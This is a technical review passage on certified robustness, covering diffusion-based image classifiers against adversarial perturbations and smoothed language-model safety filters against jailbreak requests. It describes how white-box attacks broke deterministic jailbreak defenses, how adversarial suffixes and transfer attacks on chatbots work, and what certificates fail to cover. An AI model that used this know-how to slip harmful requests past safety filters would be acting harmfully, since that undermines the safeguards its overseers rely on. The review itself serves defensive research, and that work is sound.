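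$$L = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $T$ the number of noise levels. Larger images do not make the bound worse.

In the worst case, the winning class loses probability at rate $L$ while the runner-up gains at the same rate. The certified radius is therefore the gap between their probabilities divided by $2L$. The gap cannot exceed 1, and Chen and colleagues calculate that this caps the radius at about 0.39. In the three-class example, the gap is about 0.42 and the radius would be about 0.16.

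The average radius Chen and coauthors actually reached was 0.0002 with the weights from the ELBO derivation. Equal weights raised it to 0.009, and ignoring every noise level up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. They warn that skipping those levels may make the classifier easier to certify but less robust in fact, because heavy noise hides the picture as well as the perturbation. The theorem also covers only the scoring of classes, not the preliminary search that makes the input more probable. It shows that the diffusion classifier has some robustness that no attack can remove, but it doesn't guarantee the 75.67%.

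### Teaching the classifier to read noisy images

The Lipschitz bound is loose because it assumes that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate along the attacker's entire path. Randomized smoothing avoids this because its radius grows with the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and has no fixed upper limit. But smoothing needs a classifier that can label noisy copies, and the diffusion classifier is designed for clean images. It scores a class by comparing the reconstruction with the input, so on a noisy input it would penalise a reconstruction for leaving out the noise.

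Chen and colleagues' main approach was to derive an ELBO for images that are already noisy. They call the resulting classifiers noised diffusion classifiers. As a baseline, they also tried the obvious fix of denoising each copy before classifying it.

In the exact version, the input $x_\tau$ already carries noise of strength $\sigma_\tau$. The program adds more noise to reach a higher level $t+1$, and then makes two estimates of the slightly cleaner image at level $t$. The first uses the known starting point and follows from the mathematics of Gaussian noise:

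$$\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid x_{t+1}, x_\tau] = \frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2 - \sigma_t^2)\,x_\tau + (\sigma_t^2 - \sigma_\tau^2)\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2 - \sigma_\tau^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the two images, and it lies nearer to $x_\tau$ when $t$ is close to $\tau$. The diffusion model computes the second estimate using only $x_{t+1}$ and a class label. The classifier picks the class whose estimates best match the first estimates over all noise levels above $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, the procedure reduces to the original diffusion classifier.

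The approximated version denoises the input once, treats the result as if it were the clean image, and then measures reconstruction error in the ordinary way at noise levels above $\tau$:

$$s_y = -\sum_{t>\tau} w_t\,\|h(x_\tau, \sigma_\tau) - h(x_t, \sigma_t, y)\|_2^2.$$

This takes only one more run of the network. The score now bounds an average over the noisy images one would get by denoising the input and adding fresh noise, rather than the log-probability of the input itself, so it works like an ensemble of exact classifiers.

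None of these approximations invalidates the certificate, because the smoothing theorem holds for any classifier. A poor ELBO only produces more wrong votes and a smaller radius. The guarantee is therefore much more reliable than the Bayesian argument behind the classifier.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Chen and colleagues certified 512 images each from CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The table compares the approximated classifier with DensePure, an earlier method that denoises the noisy copies with a diffusion model and passes them to an ordinary classifier. Each entry is the certified accuracy at the given ℓ2 radius.

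| Dataset and method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, approximated classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet 64×64, approximated classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet 64×64, DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the more impressive because DensePure used extra training data there and took ten times as many noisy copies per image, which allows larger certificates. The lead at radius 0.75 is smaller than it appears in the table, since an older method with specially trained classifiers had already reached 52.4%. The exact classifier reached 77.4% at radius 0.25 but only 35.7% at 0.75. Denoising first and then applying the original diffusion classifier gave 68.8% at 0.25 and 41.2% at 0.75, so the new bounds added something beyond this simple combination.

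The margins are wider on ImageNet, but the smoothed classifier labelled only 54.4% of unaltered images correctly, and 43.5% at the noise setting used for the two larger radii. The group also had to retrain the competing methods, because none came with code for this image size.

The cost is very high. Every noisy copy requires a reconstruction for each class at each noise level. Chen and colleagues put the total at $10^8$ to $10^9$ network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, depending on whether they used 100 or 1,000 noise levels. (Multiplying out their stated settings, with 10,000 copies and ten classes, gives a tenth of that, which is still at least ten million.)

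One effective way they found to save time is to use the same noisy image for all classes at a given noise level. Some noise patterns are hard to remove under any label, so sharing them makes the comparison between classes fairer, and fewer levels are needed. Eight levels were enough to maintain accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Reducing the levels from 1,000 to 100 lowered certified accuracy by 1.5 points at radius 0.25 and 3.7 points at 0.75.

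The other method, sift-and-refine, matters most when there are many classes. The program makes a rough comparison at a few noise levels, discards every class that is clearly behind, and spends the remaining computation on the rest. On ImageNet this cut the time to certify one image on a single graphics card by a factor of 30, from about $3 \times 10^6$ seconds (five weeks) to about $10^5$ seconds (28 hours). The paper's headline figure for ImageNet is a factor of 1,000, which must include other savings. Even at the faster rate, 512 images would take one card more than a year and a half, and the group acknowledges that the benefits are mainly theoretical for now.

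### Certified radii against attack budgets

The certificates limit the overall ℓ2 length of a change, while the attacks in this field usually limit the change to each value. To convert, multiply the change per value by the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who moves all of them by 8/255 produces a change of length

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

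This is more than twice the radius of 0.75 at which the approximated classifier certifies 54.5% of images. A radius of 0.75 covers every attack that changes values by at most 3 steps out of 255, and a radius of 0.25 covers only single-step changes. The Lipschitz theorem's average radius of 0.156 is too small to cover even those, because changing every value by one step produces a perturbation of length 0.22.

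Neither budget contains the other, though. A radius of 0.75 protects against an attacker who changes one value by 191 steps, which a budget of 8/255 forbids. It also covers attacks at 8/255 that change no more than 571 of the 3,072 values, but not the typical attack, which spreads small changes over the whole picture.

The mismatch grows with image size. The Bard study allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 24.3 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 32 times the largest radius at which the approximated classifier still certifies half of the CIFAR-10 images. The certificates therefore don't show whether a system would withstand the transfer attacks on chatbots. Kassis and colleagues raise the same objection to certified purification in general. They argue that the proofs need thousands of samples per input and cover only small ℓ2 changes, missing larger ones that people still can't see.

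### Purification in 2025 and 2026, and vision-language models

By 2025, researchers doubted DiffPure's original results, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the published 70.64% as an overestimate. *TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% robust accuracy both for one-step denoising and for a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. TARO's own purifier, which optimises the image instead of denoising it, remained substantially more robust, as did an earlier method, AAOpt. That is encouraging, though DiffPure also looked strong until other groups attacked it. The result can't be compared with the 75.67%, because low-frequency attacks don't keep to the usual limit on how much each value can change.

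These tests all used image classifiers, and only part of the work carries over to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The Robust Diffusion Classifier needs a fixed list of classes to compare, but a chatbot writes free text. A developer could run the preliminary likelihood search, or a purifier, on images before the chatbot sees them, as Dong and colleagues proposed after the Bard study. But the cleaned image would still go to a vulnerable vision encoder, just as DiffPure passes its output to a vulnerable classifier. The group's own combined attack defeated DiffPure on 97.5% of images at 16/255.

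Smoothing is more flexible because it can certify any decision with a fixed set of answers, including a safety filter's choice to allow or block an image. The obstacle is again that the guarantee is small for images of ordinary size.

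## How robust language models are in the worst case

Smoothing can also certify a text filter. In their study of language models, Chen and colleagues built such filters by instructing a language model to label each request safe or unsafe. They proved how many tokens of a harmful request an attacker can replace without getting it past the filter. For a filter built on GPT-4o, the average is about two tokens.

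Chen and colleagues have narrowed their claims over time. In the October 2025 abstract, they presented their guarantees as holding against "any possible attack". The November 2026 version keeps the main numbers but states each one only for a particular filter, type of noise and kind of attack. The paper's line about review on OpenReview also appears in papers from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, such as Kumar and Mishra's 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, so it was probably published there.

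### Why high scores for randomized defenses prove little

Chen and colleagues used 50 harmful prompts and full access to the defended system to attack deterministic defenses, which treat the same prompt the same way every time. Robustness fell to nearly 0% for most of the deterministic defenses they tested, though many had looked strong in black-box tests. Robustness here is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, so it measures whether the model refused, not whether its answer was harmful.

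Defenses with random steps kept high scores. They change the prompt differently on each run, so an attacker who tries a small edit can't easily tell whether a better result came from the edit or from the noise. The group designed its attack for deterministic defenses, and the attack did not converge reliably on strongly randomized ones.

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey (2025) proposed changing random characters of a prompt and pooling the model's responses. A defense that masks random words scored higher, at 82%, but Chen and colleagues think this is probably because masking adds more randomness and so is harder to attack properly. The scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking such defenses.

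In one black-box test, the randomness made the model refuse fewer attacks. Against an attack made of long, natural-looking text, the small open model Vicuna-7B refused 66% of the prompts with no defense, 30% with masking and 16% with random word replacement. Noise breaks up the short, odd-looking strings that automated attacks tend to produce, but it is much less effective against fluent text.

### The certificate as a knapsack problem

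To get a lower bound, the group smooths the filter. The program makes many noisy copies of a prompt, altering each token at random with probability $\beta$. A second model tries to restore each copy to readable text, much as diffusion purification does for images, and the filter labels the result. The smoothed filter flags the prompt if the share of copies judged harmful reaches a threshold $\tau$. That share is an estimate of

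$$g(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, f(z),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ turns into the noisy copy $z$, and $f(z)$, between 0 and 1, is the filter's verdict on that copy after restoration.

Suppose a harmful prompt $x$ has the score $p$, and an attacker replaces $d$ of its tokens to make $x'$. The filter $f$ stays the same, but the probabilities of the noisy copies change to $p(z \mid x')$. Nobody can compute $f$ for every possible copy, so the proof assumes that, of all the functions that give $x$ the score $p$, $f$ is the one that gives $x'$ the lowest score.

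Finding that function is a fractional knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag to exactly weight $p$ with the lowest total value, cutting items up where necessary. The textbook version maximizes the value, but the method is the same. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the altered prompt. The solution is to pack the items in order of value divided by weight, starting with the lowest.

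An invented example has three groups of noisy copies:

| Group | Weight (original prompt) | Value (altered prompt) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

If the original prompt scores 0.9, the solver packs all of A and B and half of C. The value is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3, so the altered prompt must still score at least 0.7. If the original scores only 0.6, the solver packs A and a third of B, and the guarantee drops to 0.2.

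No other packing has a lower value, because moving weight from an item with a high ratio to one with a low ratio reduces the total. The packed bag also corresponds to a possible filter that fits the observed score, so nobody can prove a stronger bound from $p$ alone. If the filter answers only yes or no, the items can't be divided, and the bound may be tighter. But with so many items, this version is impractical to calculate, and the group did not use it in its experiments.

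Chen lists the reduction to a knapsack problem among the results of the 2024 workshop paper. Chen and colleagues credit the underlying construction to Bojchevski and colleagues, who wrote this kind of certificate as a linear program with a greedy solution in 2020. The newer work applies it to safety filters and groups the noisy copies so that the calculation is feasible for two kinds of text noise. For both kinds, every altered prompt with $d$ replaced tokens has the same weights and values, so one calculation covers all of them.

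The same procedure recovers the Gaussian formula for images. With Gaussian noise, the ratio rises steadily in the direction from the original image to the altered one, so the solver packs everything on one side of a flat boundary. The share of the altered image's noisy copies on that side gives

$$g(x') \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $d$ is now the ℓ2 length of the change. This is the bound behind the usual certified radius.

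### Masking and random replacement

Masking blanks out each token with probability $\beta$. If the noise happens to blank out all $d$ of the replaced tokens, nothing remains to distinguish the two prompts, and the copy is equally likely under both. This has probability $\beta^d$, and the ratio is 1. In every other copy of the original prompt, at least one of the words the attacker replaced is still visible, so the copy can't have come from the altered prompt and its ratio is 0. The solver packs these first, since they add no value. Their total weight is $1-\beta^d$, and only what is left of $p$ counts toward the altered prompt:

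$$g(x') \ge p - (1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $p = 0.999$ and the group's threshold of 0.000046, a prompt with two replaced tokens scores at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, so the filter still flags it. With three, the bound is 0.999 − 0.999 = 0, so the filter is no longer guaranteed to flag the prompt. Even a filter that flagged every noisy copy ($p = 1$) would have a certified radius of only four tokens, because $0.1^4 = 0.0001$ is above the threshold and $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ is below it.

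This is much stricter than the image case. With Gaussian noise and a threshold of one half, a classifier has a positive radius if it gets 60% of noisy copies right. With masking at $\beta = 0.1$, a filter that flags 90% of the copies has a radius of zero, even at this tiny threshold. The two cases differ because a slightly altered image produces almost the same distribution of noisy copies as the original, while a replaced word remains visible in nine out of ten masked copies.

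The second kind of noise replaces each token, with probability $\beta$, with a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary. Any text can then arise from any prompt, so no ratio is exactly zero. For the same $p$, $\beta$ and $\tau$, random replacement certifies at least as many tokens as masking, unless $\beta$ is extremely close to 1. The proof turns masked text into randomly replaced text by filling the blanks with random tokens and occasionally changing a visible one. Any filter for replaced text therefore has an equivalent for masked text, so the worst case for masking is at least as bad.

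The advantage almost disappears with a realistic vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, where masking and random replacement gave the same radius in 11 of the 12 settings the group compared. Masking can also do better in practice, because the masks mark which words need restoring. When GPT-4o restored randomly replaced text, it tended to change too many words and often turned harmful ones into benign ones.

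### Certified radii for four filters

The group certified filters built on four language models, using 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and a noise rate of 0.1. For each request they drew a million noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit for $p$. The full set of certificates, including those for other settings, took about two weeks on eight graphics cards. The average certified radii, in tokens, were:

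| Filter | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For comparison, the authors estimated the largest radius that would make sense. For each request they counted $K$, the smallest number of tokens that must be removed to eliminate the harmful meaning. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, $K$ is 2, and an attacker who replaces both no longer has a harmful request. A judge that follows meaning perfectly therefore can't have a radius above $K-1$, which averaged 2.12 over the 50 requests.

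The 2.02 figure looks close to that limit, but the comparison is loose. Chen and colleagues annotated the requests themselves, without independent annotations to check their counts. The limit also applies to an ideal judge, and a real filter can exceed it. When GPT-4o replaced the diffusion model in restoring the masked text, the average radius for the Llama-3-8B filter rose from 1.82 to 2.76. The authors explain that GPT-4o can rebuild a harmful-looking request from context even after the key words have changed. A radius above the limit may therefore mean that the filter is flagging text that is no longer harmful.

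### What the suffix result covers

Many automated attacks append a string of tokens to the request without changing the request itself. For this setting, the group added 20 copies of a padding string and applied noise at a rate of 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The Llama-3-8B filter then had an average radius of 6.41 with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. Keeping the first ten tokens free of noise probably explains much of the increase, since they hold a good part of a short request.

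The 6.41 figure refers to replaced tokens within the padded region. Chen and colleagues described it in October 2025 as an average suffix length, but it does not guarantee that the filter withstands every added suffix of six tokens. Appending a suffix inserts tokens, and the proof does not cover insertions, deletions, or changes to the first ten tokens.

More noise increases the suffix radius, to 11.47 at a rate of 0.5 and to infinity at a rate of 1. At a rate of 1, the noise destroys everything after the first ten tokens, so nothing an attacker adds there can affect the result. But the filter would also keep flagging a dangerous request that ended with "Do not answer this", which a person might reasonably consider harmless. A very large suffix radius is therefore not a good goal.

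### How much depends on the threshold

At a threshold of 0.000046, the system flags a prompt when about 1 in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. The group chose this threshold by testing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, one can say with 99% confidence that its chance of flagging a noisy copy of that prompt is below 0.000046. The group did not estimate the false-alarm rate on a separate set of prompts, and it is unknown how often the system would flag ordinary users' prompts.

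Raising the threshold quickly shrinks the certified radius to zero. Across the Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o filters, the mean radius with masking was 1.64 at the group's threshold, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1. Random replacement gave almost the same figures. The zero follows from the masking formula, in which the guaranteed score can't exceed $\beta^d$. That limit is exactly 0.1 for a single replaced token at this noise rate, so a threshold of 0.1 would require proof that $p$ equals 1, which no finite sample can provide.

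The filter would also need a lot of computation because the threshold is so low. For a prompt with a score near 0.000046, the program would need tens of thousands of copies to expect even one or two to be flagged, and it has no way to identify such prompts in advance.

It also explains why the group certified filters rather than chatbots' answers. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which a judge checks the chatbot's response to each noisy copy, so the score is the probability of a safe answer. A guaranteed score of 0.000046 is enough to make a filter trigger a block. The same score would be worthless for a chatbot, because it would ensure a safe answer only about once in 22,000 tries.

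### Two limits of token-based guarantees

A better solver would not help much, since the bound is already the best that can be derived from $p$ alone. Chen and coauthors identify two deeper problems. One is that the number of tokens changed doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Replacing two words can make a harmful request harmless, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the request just as harmful. A radius of two tokens excludes almost all paraphrases, but a much larger one would include prompts that the filter should allow. They suggest that future guarantees may need a distance based on meaning.

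The other problem is that the noise is as likely to alter the few words that make a request harmful as any others. It alters all $K$ key tokens with probability $\beta^K$, and in the paper's simplified model the filter then has nothing left to detect, so $p$ can be at most $1-\beta^K$. With two key tokens and $\beta = 0.25$, that limit is 0.9375, and the masking formula then certifies one replaced token but not two. In measurements on short requests, the average radius for Llama-3-8B with masking also fell as the noise increased, from 1.82 at a noise rate of 0.1 to 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.9.

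To study longer prompts, the group repeated each request up to five times. At five repetitions, the semantic limit rose to 14.60, but the ceiling imposed by the noise reached only 7.96 and the certificate for random replacement only 6.62. Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the loss of key information in longer requests. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which the chance of losing all the key tokens shrinks with each repetition. The threshold seems a better explanation, because if an attacker replaces eight tokens, masking at a rate of 0.25 hides all eight in only about 1 copy in 65,000, below the threshold of 1 in 22,000.

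One remedy would be noise that leaves the important words unchanged, but no one has yet found a workable proof for it. Another is to give the solver more information about the filter, such as its scores on several reference prompts or a limit on how fast its output can change, like the limit the group had proved for diffusion classifiers. These extra constraints would rule out many of the contrived filters that the worst-case analysis now covers, though sorting by ratio might no longer solve the problem.

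### Later work

At least one newer certification method takes meaning into account when it adds noise, by replacing words with synonyms and filtering out less meaningful noisy copies. Synonym noise dates back to work by Ye and colleagues in 2020. Chen and colleagues point out that its certificate has the same two-ratio structure as the one for masking, but Ye and colleagues' guarantee covers only attacks that swap words for synonyms.

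Vassilev (2026), of the US standards agency NIST, approached AI security with a mathematical proof. NIST presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Chen and colleagues similarly advise that certificates should complement, not replace, monitoring, adversarial testing, access controls and human oversight.
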